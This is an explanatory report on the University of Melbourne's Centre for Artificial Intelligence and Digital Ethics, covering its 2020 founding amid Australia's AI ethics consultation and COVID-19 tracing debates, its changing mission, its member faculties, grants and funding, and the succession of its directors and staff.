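# The University of Melbourne's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Ethics: founding, structure and leadership

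## What is the Centre, and why was it set up in 2020?

The Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Ethics (CAIDE) is a small research and teaching centre at the University of Melbourne, which set it up in March 2020. Lawyers, computer scientists, philosophers and others from several faculties work there on the ethics, law and regulation of AI and other digital technology. Its offices are in Melbourne Connect, the University's innovation precinct. CAIDE's staff page, *People*, lists Jeannie Paterson, a professor at Melbourne Law School, as director in mid-2026, and Simon Coghlan and Marc Cheong, both senior lecturers in the engineering faculty, as her deputies.

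Digital ethics is the study of what is right and fair in the design and use of digital technology, including AI. Many of its questions are practical, such as whether employees who must use an app for work have really agreed to hand over the data it collects, or whether treating every defendant alike makes an algorithm fair to use in a criminal court at all. The University raised both questions in 2019, in a national debate that is the best available guide to why the Centre exists.

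### The 2019 debate on AI ethics

In April 2019 the Australian Government asked the public what a national ethics framework for AI should contain. Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency CSIRO, had written a discussion paper for the consultation, and CSIRO (2019) promised that the feedback would inform the Government's approach. Submissions on Data61's *Artificial Intelligence ethics framework* (2019) closed on 31 May. Data61 proposed eight core principles, listed in full in iTnews' *Federal govt to create AI ethics guidelines*: AI should produce a net benefit, do no harm, comply with the law, protect privacy, be fair, be transparent and explainable, let people contest its results, and have someone accountable for it.

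Some privacy specialists thought the paper was weak. Salinger Privacy (2019), a consultancy, warned that a framework that led readers to misunderstand their legal obligations could be worse than none. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the University of Melbourne's formal response of June 2019, repeats that criticism. The University supported the attempt to write a framework and argued that there is sometimes an ethical case for using automated systems, such as when automated vehicles would reduce road deaths. Its main complaint was that the paper was too narrow. Data61 had written about privacy as if the law covered only "private data", had discussed fairness only as the absence of discrimination, and had included no principle on consent.

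The University considered consent most carefully. It thought a single act of agreement was too weak a basis for using someone's data, because people may have no real choice, may not understand what they are agreeing to, and cannot foresee later uses. Their data may also affect friends and family who never agreed to anything. The University instead proposed a "reasonable expectation" test, which would limit organisations to using data for purposes and under conditions that the people affected have reason to expect and accept. It also asked for principles on accessibility for people with a disability, on enforcement, and on cheap, quick remedies for unfair treatment by AI.

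The Centre's name may include "Digital Ethics" partly because the University also objected to singling out AI. It argued that other digital technology raises the same problems of privacy, fairness and harm, and that rules for AI alone would tempt organisations to call their systems something else.

The response's section on the University's existing work in digital ethics lists only two earlier submissions, one in 2018 to the Australian Human Rights Commission and one in 2019 to the Commission and the World Economic Forum. In the first, the University argued for "human rights by default and by design", meaning that developers should consider rights from the start of a project rather than repair a finished product. It also wanted a Technology Commissioner inside the Human Rights Commission. University staff argued that the challenges were "not merely or primarily technological", so a framework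 should draw on law, the humanities, the social sciences and disability research as well as computing. They described themselves as a community of researchers from a range of fields and did not mention a centre or a plan for one.

Paterson contributed to the submission, as did Tim Miller, the computer scientist who became the Centre's other founding director. Reeva Lederman, Liz Sonenberg and Mark Taylor also contributed, and all three sat on the steering committee listed in the Centre's first annual report (CAIDE, 2020). Nine months before the Centre existed, several of its first leaders and advisers had therefore written together on its subject and argued that it needed more than one discipline. This shows a working group that a centre could make permanent, though it does not prove that the submission led to the Centre.

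In November 2019 the Government replaced the discussion paper with eight AI Ethics Principles. The list in Digital Watch's *Australia issues AI ethics principles* includes reliability and safety, which is close to the "robustness" the University had criticised as missing. Consent still had no principle of its own. The principles came without any explanatory or supporting material, as Salinger Privacy noted, so it was unclear how to apply them.

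### The launch

Paterson and Miller recorded a launch video about the Centre's origins, "How did CAIDE come about?", dated 9 April 2020, but the annual report gives only its title and date. In their opening note to the report, the two directors write about the pandemic and the network they hoped to build. They do not say who first proposed the Centre or how the University came to agree.

Melbourne Law School's later article *From education to precision use, AI Centre eyes next five years* says the Centre began in anticipation of AI's growth, so that regulation, research and public understanding would keep pace with it. This explanation probably involves some hindsight, since the article dates from about five years after the founding, when generative AI had become an everyday product. Haymet (2026), speaking as Australia's Chief Scientist at an event to relaunch the Centre, said that few people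 in the early 2020s could have anticipated the speed of what followed, and that nobody he knew had. The documents of 2019 and 2020 suggest that the Centre was responding to existing problems with privacy, consent and automated decisions, on which the Government was making policy.

The Centre was established in March 2020, according to its current website and its report for 2021 (CAIDE, 2021). The closest thing to a founding day is the date of the launch address by Alan Finkel, then Chief Scientist. The published text, *AI on my device, not in the cloud* (Finkel, 2020), is dated Monday 30 March 2020. The web version has "Monday 20 March", which must be a slip, as 20 March was a Friday. The University announced the Centre publicly in April, and the technology news site iTnews reported the announcement on 7 April. The directors' video came out on 9 April and a video of Finkel's address on 28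 April.

The Centre's list of media articles for 2020 includes two from before its founding, one from January by Coghlan and Kobi Leins and one from February by Leins alone. Coghlan and Leins were both research fellows in digital ethics at the School of Computing and Information Systems.

Finkel centred his address on the contrast between the computer in *Star Trek*, which processes everything on board the ship, and a phone, which sends its owner's words to a distant server. Companies that run such servers can identify people, track them and share their information. He hoped the Centre would guide AI towards two goals. The first was that the pace of innovation should never override human rights while servers remained unavoidable. He cited his family's history in support, as the Nazis had used punch cards and tabulating machines to find their victims, including many of his father's relatives.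 The second, longer-term goal was phones powerful enough to run AI without a server. The Centre's later work fits the first goal, but nothing in its stated mission corresponds to the second, which is a task for hardware and software engineers.

Finkel also connected the Centre to the previous year's debate. He said the Government's new principles required actions to "give them meaning and purpose". He expected the Centre to become "a connective tissue across the University" by bringing AI into all fields of study.

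Finkel did not mention the pandemic, although the Centre's introduction to its transcript of the speech noted that he was then playing an integral role in the national response to COVID-19. He gave the address by video, but phrases such as "I stand here today" suggest that he wrote it for an audience in the room. Haymet recalled in 2026 that the world shut down not long after the launch, but Paterson and Miller wrote at the end of 2020 that they had launched "precisely at the outset of the COVID-19 pandemic" and had to change their strategy for the year.

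The change meant working online. The directors' main aim for 2020 was to build a network, and they thought some of their online events would not have worked as well in earlier years. By its own count, CAIDE held five public events in 2020, drew more than 1,500 event registrations and gained 896 newsletter subscribers. Its first Summer Research Academy, a programme for doctoral students and early-career researchers, ran online from November 2020 to February 2021 with 33 participants. Eight came from other universities, including two from Italy and the UK. One of the Centre's first two PhD scholars deferred until Australia reopened its borders.

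### Why COVID-19 tracking came first

In 2020 governments turned to phones and other devices to help with contact tracing (finding people who had recently been near an infected person) and to check that people stayed in isolation. iTnews' *Melbourne Uni's new AI and digital ethics centre already concerned about COVID-19* gives examples. Europe's privacy watchdog was calling for one joint digital solution in place of many national ones that might breach privacy law. In New Zealand, authorities were asking people to consent to police tracking of their phones. Western Australia had rushed through rules that let it put surveillance devices in the homes of people ordered to isolate, or make them wear trackers.

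Paterson used these events to explain the Centre's purpose. In the University of Melbourne's announcement, *New centre to address AI and digital ethics*, she said that it was "not enough to talk about fairness and accountability in the abstract". In her view, a society chooses which values to protect as technology advances, and policy, law reform and regulation can proceed only once it is clear about those values and how they apply in Australian communities. She gave the example of the pandemic, in which she thought digital control measures had obvious public health benefits and posed equally obvious threats to privacy and autonomy.

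Miller said that the use of AI for complex decisions in business, medicine and the technology sector was growing very fast, and that "our social understanding of it should keep pace". He wanted the Centre to bring about a dialogue between government and the technology sector. Because the pandemic had made people more dependent on devices and the internet, he also wanted researchers to look for gaps in the technical and legal framework of life online. A tracing app required both the understanding of systems already in use that Miller emphasised and Paterson's approach of settling values before making law.

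The app also raised most of the consent issues that the University had described in 2019. People may feel that they cannot refuse an app in a health emergency, officials may later find other uses for the data, and one person's phone holds information about people who were nearby. A lawyer can explain what protection the law provides, but whether people actually get that protection depends on what the app records and where it sends the data, which is a question for a computer scientist.

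The pandemic also shaped the Centre's early work. The Australian Government released its tracing app, COVIDSafe, in late April 2020, within weeks of the Centre's announcement. On 24 April Leins, Coghlan and Cheong published an article in *Pursuit*, the University's online magazine, asking whether Australia needed a tracking app and whether it would be safe. Three days later Leins discussed COVIDSafe on Sky News and Cheong discussed it on the radio station Triple M. A panel on privacy after the pandemic followed in May, and an article in June on how tools for a health emergency can become tools of oppression. The Centre's manager, Adam Lodders, and Paterson published a paper in the *Alternative Law Journal* on how to evaluate COVIDSafe. CAIDE itemised nine broadcast and podcast appearances for 2020, although its headline figure is ten, and four of the nine have the pandemic or COVIDSafe in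 the title.

The pandemic was the Centre's largest public subject that year, but its staff also published on unrelated topics, such as violence against animals in video games. Its pandemic work also went beyond tracking. Lockdown moved university exams online, and Paterson later recalled that the Centre's work on software for supervising them "took off" in that period.

### Events that look like a second founding

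The Centre dates from 2020. In May 2021, according to Melbourne Law School's *MLS News August 2021* (2021), it launched the Ninian Stephen Law Program, a four-year programme on how lawyers deal with new technology. The Menzies Foundation funded the programme with the Centre's first large outside grant. COVID-19 forced the Centre to cancel the official launch event, so it instead held an oration and launch on 21 October 2021, where Cathy Foley, Finkel's successor as Chief Scientist, spoke. The "relaunch" on 22 April 2026, where Haymet spoke, marked renewed funding for the same Centre.

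### The mission, then and now

The Centre set out a vision and a mission in its report for 2020. The statement on its current website is shorter and differs in several places.

| | 2020 report | Present website |
|---|---|---|
| Central aim | Encourage cross-disciplinary research, teaching and leadership in AI and digital ethics at the University | Explore the "impact, deployment and governance of emerging technology across society" |
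| Standard for technology | "fair, transparent and accountable" introduction, use and evaluation | "fair, safe and accountable use of automated systems" |
| Government, business and other organisations | Ensure that they "are held to high standards of ethics and equity" | Assist them "to hold themselves to the highest standards of ethics and equity" |
| Graduates and the community | Give them the knowledge to "engage with these issues" | Equip them to deploy automated systems in line with public and regulatory expectations |

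Cross-disciplinary work is central to both descriptions of the Centre. The standard they set for technology has hardly changed, although one adjective is different. The University had already used "fair, safe and accountable" in its April 2020 announcement, and CAIDE still lists transparency among the issues it examines.

The line about organisations has changed more. In 2020 the Centre wanted to ensure that governments and companies were held to a high standard; now it offers to help them hold themselves to one. The newer wording more accurately describes what a university centre can do, since the Centre has never had any power to enforce a standard. It is also gentler, and readers who want an independent critic of government and industry may like it less. The page includes no reason for the change.

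The scope is also wider now. The 2020 vision was largely to build up a field inside one university, and the mission was to do this through PhD students and postdoctoral fellows, seed funding (small internal grants to start new projects), new subjects, events, submissions to government and a network of partners. CAIDE's home page now states its aim as building "research, teaching, policy and regulatory expertise" both at the University and in the wider community, and the rules for its latest seed funding repeat that aim (CAIDE, 2026).

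The line about graduates used to be about engaging with the issues and is now about deploying the systems. Paterson has described a similar shift for the Centre's next five years. She told the Melbourne Law School that the early work had laid the groundwork for public literacy about AI, and that the next phase "moves from the general to the precise", meaning targeted responses to abuses such as deepfakes, and support for particular uses of AI in justice, mental health and education.

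## How is the Centre organised, and who pays for it?

CAIDE has a staff of four. The director and her two deputies are academics, each employed by a faculty. The fourth is the project coordinator, Abi Ward, whom CAIDE's staff page lists under the law school in one table and under the Centre in another. Nearly everyone else who works with CAIDE belongs to a faculty or an outside organisation and gives the Centre some of their time.

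According to CAIDE's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the two directors on the founding team had help from Lodders, who came from the Victorian Department of Premier and Cabinet, and project officer Gabby Bush. The research fellows Coghlan, Cheong and Leins wrote many of the Centre's articles and helped teach its main subject, but they worked under Lederman in the computing school.

This arrangement helped the Centre keep people. When Coghlan's and Cheong's fellowships ended in late 2021, the computing school gave both lecturing posts, and they continued working with CAIDE. The Centre's own posts look less secure. According to CAIDE's *End of Year Report 2021* (2021), its research manager, Yvette Maker, had left for an ongoing job at the University of Tasmania. The contract of Tyne Sumner, a coordinator who developed new subjects, had also run out.

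A project on gender bias in AI, which began in 2020, illustrates how the Centre works with the university's schools and an outside funder. CAIDE brought together researchers from computing and the Faculty of Arts, and the bank Unibank paid $50,000 (all sums here are in Australian dollars unless marked otherwise). Leah Ruppanner, from the School of Social and Political Sciences, and Cheong worked on it with Sheilla Njoto, a doctoral student on one of the Centre's first two scholarships. Ruppanner and Cheong also supervised Njoto's thesis on "gendered algorithms" with Lea Frermann from computing. The Centre contributed the scholarship and the introductions, and the senior researchers kept their jobs in their own schools.

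### Which faculties take part

CAIDE has not been consistent about which faculties are its members, meaning those that formally take part in the Centre. Its first annual report mentioned "our four member faculties" without naming them together. However, CAIDE drew its steering committee from these faculties, and the committee members' affiliations suggest that they were Law, Engineering, Arts and Science. Three more recent versions of the list appear on CAIDE's home page, in its rules for its 2026 seed funding, and in the call for applications to the same scheme (CAIDE, 2026).

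| | 2020 | Home page | 2026 seed funding rules | 2026 call for applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and Information Technology | Member | Founder | Founder | Member |
| Law | Member | Founder | Founder | Member |
| Arts | Member | Member | Collaborator | Not listed |
| Science | Member | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Education | Not listed | Member | Collaborator | Not listed |
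| Medicine, Dentistry and Health Sciences | Not listed | Member | Supporter | Member |
| Chancellery (central administration) | Not listed | "Support from the University" | Supporter | Member |

Chancellery is not a faculty, so "member faculty" in the call for applications may mean a part of the University that contributes money. That would explain why the call's list omits Arts and Education, which the rules describe only as collaborators. The difference between the lists matters to applicants because every team must include someone from a member faculty. A philosopher and an education researcher would qualify under the home page's list, but under the call's list they would need a colleague from law, engineering, medicine or Chancellery.

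Science no longer appears in any of the three recent versions, and CAIDE doesn't explain why in any of them. The faculty still had some connection with the Centre after 2020. A science student did an internship there for course credit in 2021. In 2024, according to CAIDE's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Michael Wildenauer taught a law subject on science and AI to a class that included master's students in chemistry, geoscience, mathematics and statistics. Science may have stopped contributing money, or the Centre's interests may have changed. The second explanation has a little support, since the newcomers are Medicine and Education, and health and education are two of the Centre's five research themes for 2026. But this is a guess, and both could be true.

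Melbourne Law School most likely administers the Centre, but the Centre's offices are at Melbourne Connect. CAIDE's brochure *Demystifying AI and Digital Ethics* (2024) includes the phrase "Based at Melbourne Law School" near the front and gives an address on Level 8 of Melbourne Connect at the back. The law school employs the director, the staff list shows the coordinator as law school staff, and in 2020 the Centre's web pages were part of the law school's site. The law school itself describes the Centre as "housed in Melbourne Connect", and at the end of 2021 the directors were pleased to be back in an office with their doctoral students and colleagues from the computing school.

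### The committee and the board

In 2020 the steering committee had five members, all from the University. Howard Bondell came from the Centre for Data Science, Lederman from computing, Greg Restall from historical and philosophical studies and Mark Taylor from law. The fifth, Liz Sonenberg, was a pro vice-chancellor, a member of the University's senior management. The committee's task was to help the directors develop a research agenda and find collaborators.

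By mid-2026 CAIDE listed an advisory board of eight. Only Sonenberg and Taylor remained from the original five. Sonenberg, Tom Drummond and Sarita Rosenstock are in engineering, where Drummond holds a chair in digital innovation and Rosenstock is a lecturer in fairness. Samuel Baron, a philosopher in Arts, is also the academic convenor for AI research. Jeanne Marie Iorio works on early childhood education and Solange Glasser on the psychology of music. Carmel Mulhern, a company director, is the only member from outside the University.

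The board does not match the list of member faculties. It has nobody from Medicine, Dentistry and Health Sciences, which supports the Centre, but it includes Glasser, whose faculty, Fine Arts and Music, is not on any of the lists of members. Glasser had worked on one of the Centre's seed-funded projects in 2021, so people may join the board through their work with CAIDE more than as faculty representatives. Only one of the eight board members is an outsider, which is few for a centre that advises other organisations on accountability, although the board's name suggests its role is only advisory.

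CAIDE may have renamed the committee. The 2020 report lists Taylor on the "Steering Committee" in one place and the "CAIDE Advisory Board" in another, and in 2026 CAIDE still said that a steering committee would advise on which seed projects to fund. If these are now two separate bodies, the staff page lists the members of only one.

Some programmes have had their own boards. The group for art and digital ethics, which the Centre calls CAIDE AAIDE, has a steering committee that includes curators, literary scholars and media theorists. The Ninian Stephen Law Program has an advisory board. The Menzies Foundation's *Shaping Leadership for the Legal Profession of Tomorrow* lists among its members the judge Susan Kenny, the Centre's two founding directors and Liz Gillies, the Foundation's chief executive. The Foundation could therefore advise on the programme it was funding. This is common with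 philanthropic grants, but it is relevant to anyone reading the programme's findings.

### Doctoral places and affiliates

Each of the Centre's "cross-disciplinary" doctoral candidates belongs to two faculties. Of the six in mid-2026, five were in engineering and a second faculty, which was fine arts and music for Xanthe Lowe-Brown, education for Brian Martin, arts for Maddi Cushion, and law for Elisa Shioji and Aidan McLoughney. The sixth, Joshua Rose, was in arts and law. CAIDE awarded two scholarships in 2020 and reported two more in 2021, but did not publish their value in either year's report. Its headline figures for 2021 include nine students, but its list of names has eight.

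Another six graduate researchers are affiliates of the Centre and belong to a single faculty, either law or engineering. Beyond the students, CAIDE sorts its affiliates into a few groups:

- **Research theme leaders** run the five themes. There are thirteen, including all four members of staff. Others are Caitlin Hitchcock, from psychological sciences, Inbar Levy, from law, and Jacinthe Flore, who lectures in the history and philosophy of science.
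- **Research collaborators** are mostly established researchers or practitioners, and some work elsewhere. The seven include Steven Bird, who directs a language laboratory at Charles Darwin University, and the barrister Sam Blashki.
- **Research associates** tend to be more junior. At least four of the seven, among them Mariam Nadeem and Andrew Lim, first came to CAIDE as interns.

The Centre's largest published figure for its affiliates is 56, for 2021. It had listed 17 associates a year earlier and reported adding 38 researchers in between. The figure of 56 is about right, since the three lists of names in the 2021 appendix contain 58 different people, counting once a professor whose name is spelled two ways.

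The number of affiliates is a poor measure of the Centre's size. In 2020 CAIDE described its associates as people who did research, spoke at events, worked on grants or teaching, or promoted the Centre, roles that involve very different amounts of work. Nineteen of the people on the 2021 list were there because of seed grants. Under the 2026 rules, University researchers on a seed-funded project may call themselves "CAIDE affiliated" while they are active on it. For many of the 56, affiliation may have meant working with the Centre on one small project.

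### Grants for particular projects

CAIDE's annual reports mainly record activities and people and contain no accounts, so its total income cannbe calculated from them. The University and the faculties also support the Centre, and the directors thanked both in 2020, but no figure for this support has been published. Much of it must be salaries, since the home faculties employ the academics who run the Centre and lead most of its research.

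More is known about grants for particular projects, mostly from CAIDE's own reports. CAIDE left out the amount of the grant for a study of telephone companies' chatbots, but *University of Melbourne*, from the Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN), which represents phone and internet users, gives it. The grant's dates come from the University of Melbourne's *Questioning the Chatbot*.

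| Funder | Work | Amount | Date or term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unibank | Gender bias in AI | $50,000 | 2020 |
| University of Melbourne, teaching grant | Tools to show students how algorithms become biased | $20,000 | 2020 |
| University of Melbourne, India seed grant | Consent and fairness in Australian and Indian data law | Not stated | 2020 |
| Technical University of Munich, ethics institute | Local approaches to AI during and after COVID-19 | Not stated | 2020 |
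| University of Zurich, jointly with CAIDE | How people compare machines, humans and animals | Not stated | 2020 |
| Melbourne Law School | Surveillance technology at work | $8,372 | 2021 |
| ACCAN | Telephone companies' chatbots | $54,003 | 2021–2022 |
| Menzies Foundation | Ninian Stephen Law Program | Not stated | Four years from 2021 |
| Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade | Legal advice on new technology in Viet Nam | Not stated | Two years |
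| Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade | Inclusive design of AI for health care, with Indian partners | Part of a round worth over $1.6 million | Awarded August 2023 |

The four known amounts total $132,375, of which $28,372 came from the University. These are small sums for research. The law school's $8,372 went to a grant proposal that three interns had drafted as a training exercise.

The Menzies grant was probably much larger, because the programme had its own research fellow, Fahimeh Abedi, who joined in 2021 and co-wrote its main report, released in March 2024. CAIDE's announcement of the grant, *Ninian Stephen Law Program*, described the programme as "powered by Menzies Foundation" but did not state the amount.

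CAIDE says the programme also led to another grant-funded project, in Viet Nam, which aims to help lawyers there give sound advice on new technology. The foreign affairs department funded it through its Cyber and Critical Technology Cooperation Program. CAIDE reported winning the grant but again did not give the amount.

*Australia-India Cyber and Critical Technology Partnership grants*, a Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade media release of 31 August 2023, lists six projects with a combined value of more than $1.6 million, which sets an upper limit on the grant for the India project. An equal split would give each project about $270,000, but the department did not say that it had split the money equally. It named India's National Academy of Legal Studies and Research as the project's lead, with CAIDE and the firm Ikigai Law as partners, so the Centre's own share was probably well below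 the whole grant.

None of the outside funders in the table is a technology company, which is to the Centre's credit, given how often it comments on such companies. Telstra, Australia's largest telecommunications company, was on CAIDE's list of partners in 2020, but the Centre reported no money from it. A year later, the Centre took a consumer body's grant to examine the telecommunications industry's chatbots. The two overseas projects are partly Australian diplomacy. The foreign affairs department said it supports work of this kind to promote an "open, free, rules-based" region.

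In 2024 CAIDE also published a list of grants that its members had won. These should not be counted as the Centre's income, because such money normally goes to the project and to the universities of the people who run it. The grants include 25,000 Canadian dollars from the Canadian government to a team that included Cheong, for work on anti-racism and technology ethics, and two University teaching grants, of $9,500 and $30,000, that name Coghlan. Paterson was on a team that had an Australian Research Council grant on the fair treatment of customers.

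### Seed funding

The Centre gives out some of its money as seed funding. In 2020 it made one award, to a team led by Fabio Mattioli that studied pilots' attitudes to digital assistants in the cockpit. In 2021 it supported five projects, two of them through a separate round for art. The 2026 round offered up to four grants of at most $20,000 each, or up to $80,000 in total, for 18-month projects.

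The conditions for 2026 are strict for such small grants. Teams cannot spend the money on travel, conferences or the salaries of existing University staff, and they need permission to pay anyone outside the University. They must send CAIDE an update every quarter, return any unspent money, and start within six months or risk losing the grant. The lead researcher must already have a salaried academic post at the University, so a faculty pays for the researcher's time, the most expensive part of the work, as with the Centre's own staff.

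### The five-year renewal

At the end of 2024 Paterson, Coghlan and Cheong announced "successful funding to allow CAIDE to continue for a further five years". They did not name the funder or the amount. Melbourne Law School later reported the renewal, as did Haymet at the relaunch, but neither gave those details. The directors' wording suggests that the Centre might have closed without the money. The announcement came nearly five years after the founding, so the original funding may also have been for about five years.

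In the 2026 seed funding rules, CAIDE names Chancellery and the Faculty of Medicine, Dentistry and Health Sciences as its supporters, alongside the two founding faculties. This is the best clue to the source of the renewal money, most of which probably came from inside the University. If so, CAIDE depends on the University's budget to exist and uses outside grants for particular projects. It would then be fairly independent of industry but much less independent of the University, which is awkward because one of its research themes is the use of AI in education.

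It is also unclear when the five years end. They would run to the end of 2029 if counted from the start of 2025, but the money could last until 2031 if the new term began only with the relaunch.

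## Who has led the Centre, and how has its leadership changed?

Paterson, a law professor, and Miller, a computing professor, ran CAIDE together when it opened. Miller later moved to the University of Queensland, most likely in 2023. By mid-2024 Paterson was using the title of director, and Coghlan and Cheong became her deputies that year. The table lists the people who have held the Centre's main posts, based on what CAIDE published about its team in 2020 and 2021 and its mid-2026 staff list.

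| | 2020 | 2021 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeannie Paterson | Co-director | Co-director | Director |
| Tim Miller | Co-director | Co-director | Not listed |
| Simon Coghlan | Research fellow | Research fellow, then lecturer | Deputy director |
| Marc Cheong | Research fellow | Research fellow, then senior lecturer | Deputy director |
| Kobi Leins | Research fellow | Research fellow | Not listed |
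| Adam Lodders | Manager | Left by the end of the year | Not listed |
| Gabby Bush | Project officer | Still on the team | Not listed |
| Yvette Maker | Not listed | Research manager, then left | Not listed |
| Abi Ward | Not listed | Not listed | Project coordinator |

### The founding directors

Paterson came to AI from contract and consumer law. According to Melbourne Law School's *Professor Jeannie Paterson*, she co-wrote a widely used contract law textbook with Andrew Robertson, and the High Court of Australia and the Supreme Court of Canada have cited her work. She also wrote reviews for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates companies and financial services, and for the royal commission on banking. Her title in the Law Society of NSW's *Professor Jeannie Marie Paterson* (2021) was Professor of Law (Consumer Protection and Emerging Technologies).

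Consumer law leads naturally to the regulation of AI because it deals with bargains between a company and someone who knows much less about the product. Two of Paterson's 2023 publications, both in the Centre for AI and Digital Ethics' *CAIDE Publications*, apply old legal ideas to new systems. One is about the duty of care owed by providers of "robo-advisers", which are programs that give financial advice. The other, written with Elise Bant, is about mistakes in contracts formed by algorithms. Contract law often depends on what a party knew or intended. A program has no intentions for a court to examine, so it is hard to say when a company has knowingly taken advantage of a customer's mistake.

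Miller's main subject was explainable AI, research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. IPAA ACT's *Professor Tim Miller*, a biography from his time as co-director, places his work between AI, interaction design and cognitive science. Cognitive science matters here because an explanation can be technically correct and still useless to the person who receives it. One of his 2021 papers is on contrastive explanation, which answers the question "why this and not that?" For instance, someone refused a loan usually wants to know why the bank turned them down and what would have changed the answer, rather than a full account of the bank's calculations.

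Miller also worked with Eduardo Velloso and Henrietta Lyons on how people challenge such decisions. Lyons was a doctoral student whose research CAIDE considered closely aligned with its own. Their 2023 paper is about people's preference for having a human rather than another algorithm review a decision.

This is probably where the two founders' fields complemented each other best. Law could set the standard a decision has to meet and make someone responsible for correcting it, while computing could establish what can be learned about how a system reached it. The failed loan applicant needs both, because a right to object is of little use unless they can find out what went wrong and someone has to act on it. Paterson, Miller and Bush combined the two in a 2021 article on using transparency to contest differential pricing, which means charging customers different prices for the same thing.

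### The first team

Neither founder was a philosopher, but the research fellows filled this gap in the centre's expertise. CAIDE introduced Coghlan in 2020 as a moral philosopher and veterinarian who researched companion robots for older people and how animals interact with computers. Cheong had a background in data science and had written his doctorate on inferring social behaviour from Twitter data, but he was also interested in existentialism and the theory of knowledge. Leins had managed programmes for the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross in fields such as disarmament and humanitarian law, then studied whether the law of armed conflict prohibits or limits weapons that use nanotechnology.

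Their supervisor, Lederman, led the computing school's digital ethics group and specialised in health information systems. The Centre's ethicists therefore worked in the computing school from the beginning, rather than in a philosophy department.

Lodders and Bush ran the Centre day to day. Lodders, the Academic and Research Programs Manager, had worked on data policy and "ethical analytics" for the Victorian Government and before that had been executive officer of the University's Networked Society Institute. Bush came from the consulting firm ThinkPlace in Canberra and had earlier run a United Nations project in Samoa on putting government services online. They also led the Centre's three submissions to federal inquiries in 2020, two by Lodders and one by Bush. The directors wrote that CAIDE's operation and impact "would not have been possible" without them.

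Bush stayed longer than Lodders and moved partly into art, helping to found the Centre's art group in 2021 and to make *Scrape Elegy*, which was shown at Science Gallery Melbourne in 2022. Bush was still on the art group's steering committee in July 2024.

### The turnover of 2021

Lodders had left by the end of 2021, when the Centre for AI and Digital Ethics' *CAIDE End of Year Report* (2021) called him its former manager. Maker, the research manager, was leaving too. She was not on the 2020 team, so she held the post for at most a little over a year. Their similar job titles suggest that she took over some of his work, but CAIDE did not describe her as his successor.

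Maker was also a senior research fellow, and the directors thanked her particularly for championing research on AI and disability and for hosting the Summer Research Academy. She continued to write with her former colleagues after moving to the law faculty in Tasmania. In June 2022 she and five co-authors published an article on whether sentience was the right thing to debate about chatbots, and in 2024 she and Paterson published a handbook chapter on AI and consumer protection.

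At the end of 2021, Coghlan gained a new lecturing post in digital ethics, which let him teach two of the Centre's subjects and continue to lead its research on AI in health care and on animals. Cheong became a senior lecturer in information systems, a position CAIDE described as ongoing. Both later became deputies at the Centre.

It is less clear what happened to Leins. In 2021, CAIDE named her as a research fellow who had contributed to a submission on privacy law, but its news of the fellows at the end of that year covered only the other two. Her last article in the Centre's *Media Publications and Talks*, a dated list of the team's public work, is from January 2021.

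### When Miller left

The University of Queensland's *Professor Tim Miller* mentions his earlier post at Melbourne without giving dates, so the date of his move has to be inferred from other evidence. The Centre for AI and Digital Ethics still called Paterson and Miller its co-directors on 15 June 2022, in an entry about facial recognition in shops. In February 2023 Miller appeared on television to discuss a ban on ChatGPT in Victorian education, and in April he and Paterson spoke about ChatGPT on SBS radio. Those entries show that he was still working with the Centre, but they don't give his job title, and he could have done this work from Brisbane.

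The other clue is a seminar notice, the University of Queensland's *Summer of AI 2023 Keynotes* (2023), which announced a welcome for "two new Professors of AI", Miller and Shane Culpepper. An Australian summer runs from December to February, so "summer 2023" could mean the start or the end of the year. If it means the start, Miller was already in Queensland when he gave the April interview. The end of the year fits the Centre's list a little better, especially the television appearance about a Victorian policy. He probably moved after April 2023, but an earlier move is quite possible.

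In *Tim Miller*, Miller gives his current post as TIET-UQ Chair of Data Science and says he is also an honorary professor at Melbourne. He continued to work for the Centre for a while after the move. He co-wrote the Ninian Stephen Law Program's main report, released in March 2024, with two others, and CAIDE's brochure that July included him in a photograph of its team in Viet Nam. By mid-2026, he was not on CAIDE's list of people, even among the research collaborators from other institutions. His honorary post seems to tie him more to the University than to the Centre.

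### From co-director to director

Paterson's change of title is also hard to date, because other organisations copied her biography at different times. In February 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024) called her "Founding co-director", which would be true whatever her title was then. Singapore Management University's *Jeannie Marie Paterson* lists her as "Director" and as a current member of the same expert group. The Government had set the group up to last until 30 June 2024, so the Singapore biography most likely dates from the first half of that year. Yet in May 2024 *Professor Jeannie Marie Paterson*, in the University's own magazine, Pursuit, still called her "Co-director" at the top of the page.

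So the new title was probably in use by the middle of 2024. Paterson may have been sole director in practice since Miller left, with her title changing later. When CAIDE reported on 2024, it announced the new deputies but no change to her position.

Some web pages still give Paterson's old title. *Professor Jeannie Paterson*, on the website of the University of Melbourne's psychology school, listed her as co-director in August 2026, as did ADM+S's *Prof Jeannie Paterson* in May. ADM+S is a national research centre on automated decision-making, and she is an affiliate. Her law school profile gives her title as "Co-director" at the top and "Director" under her responsibilities. The co-director titles are out of date and aren't evidence of a second director, since CAIDE's staff list has only one.

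The Australian Cyber Conference's *Jeannie Marie Paterson* (2024) and the Broad Institute's *Jeannie Marie Paterson* make the opposite error by calling Paterson the "founding Director", which leaves out Miller. The law school more accurately calls her the "cofounding director".

Coghlan became the Centre's first deputy director in 2024. Cheong began that year as associate director and later became co-deputy. CAIDE reported both of Cheong's roles in a note written at the end of the year, so the co-deputy appointment must have been made, or at least decided, by then. All three signed the note, headed "A note from our directors".

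The leadership was the same in mid-2026, when Cheong also had the title of Digital Ethics Advisor. Ward, the project coordinator, also helps lead the research theme on health and wellbeing. In September 2026 the law school still listed Paterson as director, and there is no sign of a later change.

### The balance between law and computing

In 2020 law and computing each had a director, but now only law does. The engineering faculty employs both deputies, so two of the Centre's three academic leaders come from the computing side. That majority doesn't necessarily mean that the balance between the two fields has survived or tipped towards computing.

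The deputies' faculty doesn't reliably show what they work on, though. Coghlan is a philosopher. Cheong is interested in social media, the effects of technology on society, and work that connects philosophy with information systems, according to author notes at the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln. The three directors began their 2024 note with a joke about a lawyer, a philosopher and a computer scientist walking into a bar. Cheong must be the computer scientist, and his training fits that description. But Miller worked on AI methods themselves, including how systems plan and how they explain their decisions, which is not the main field of either deputy.

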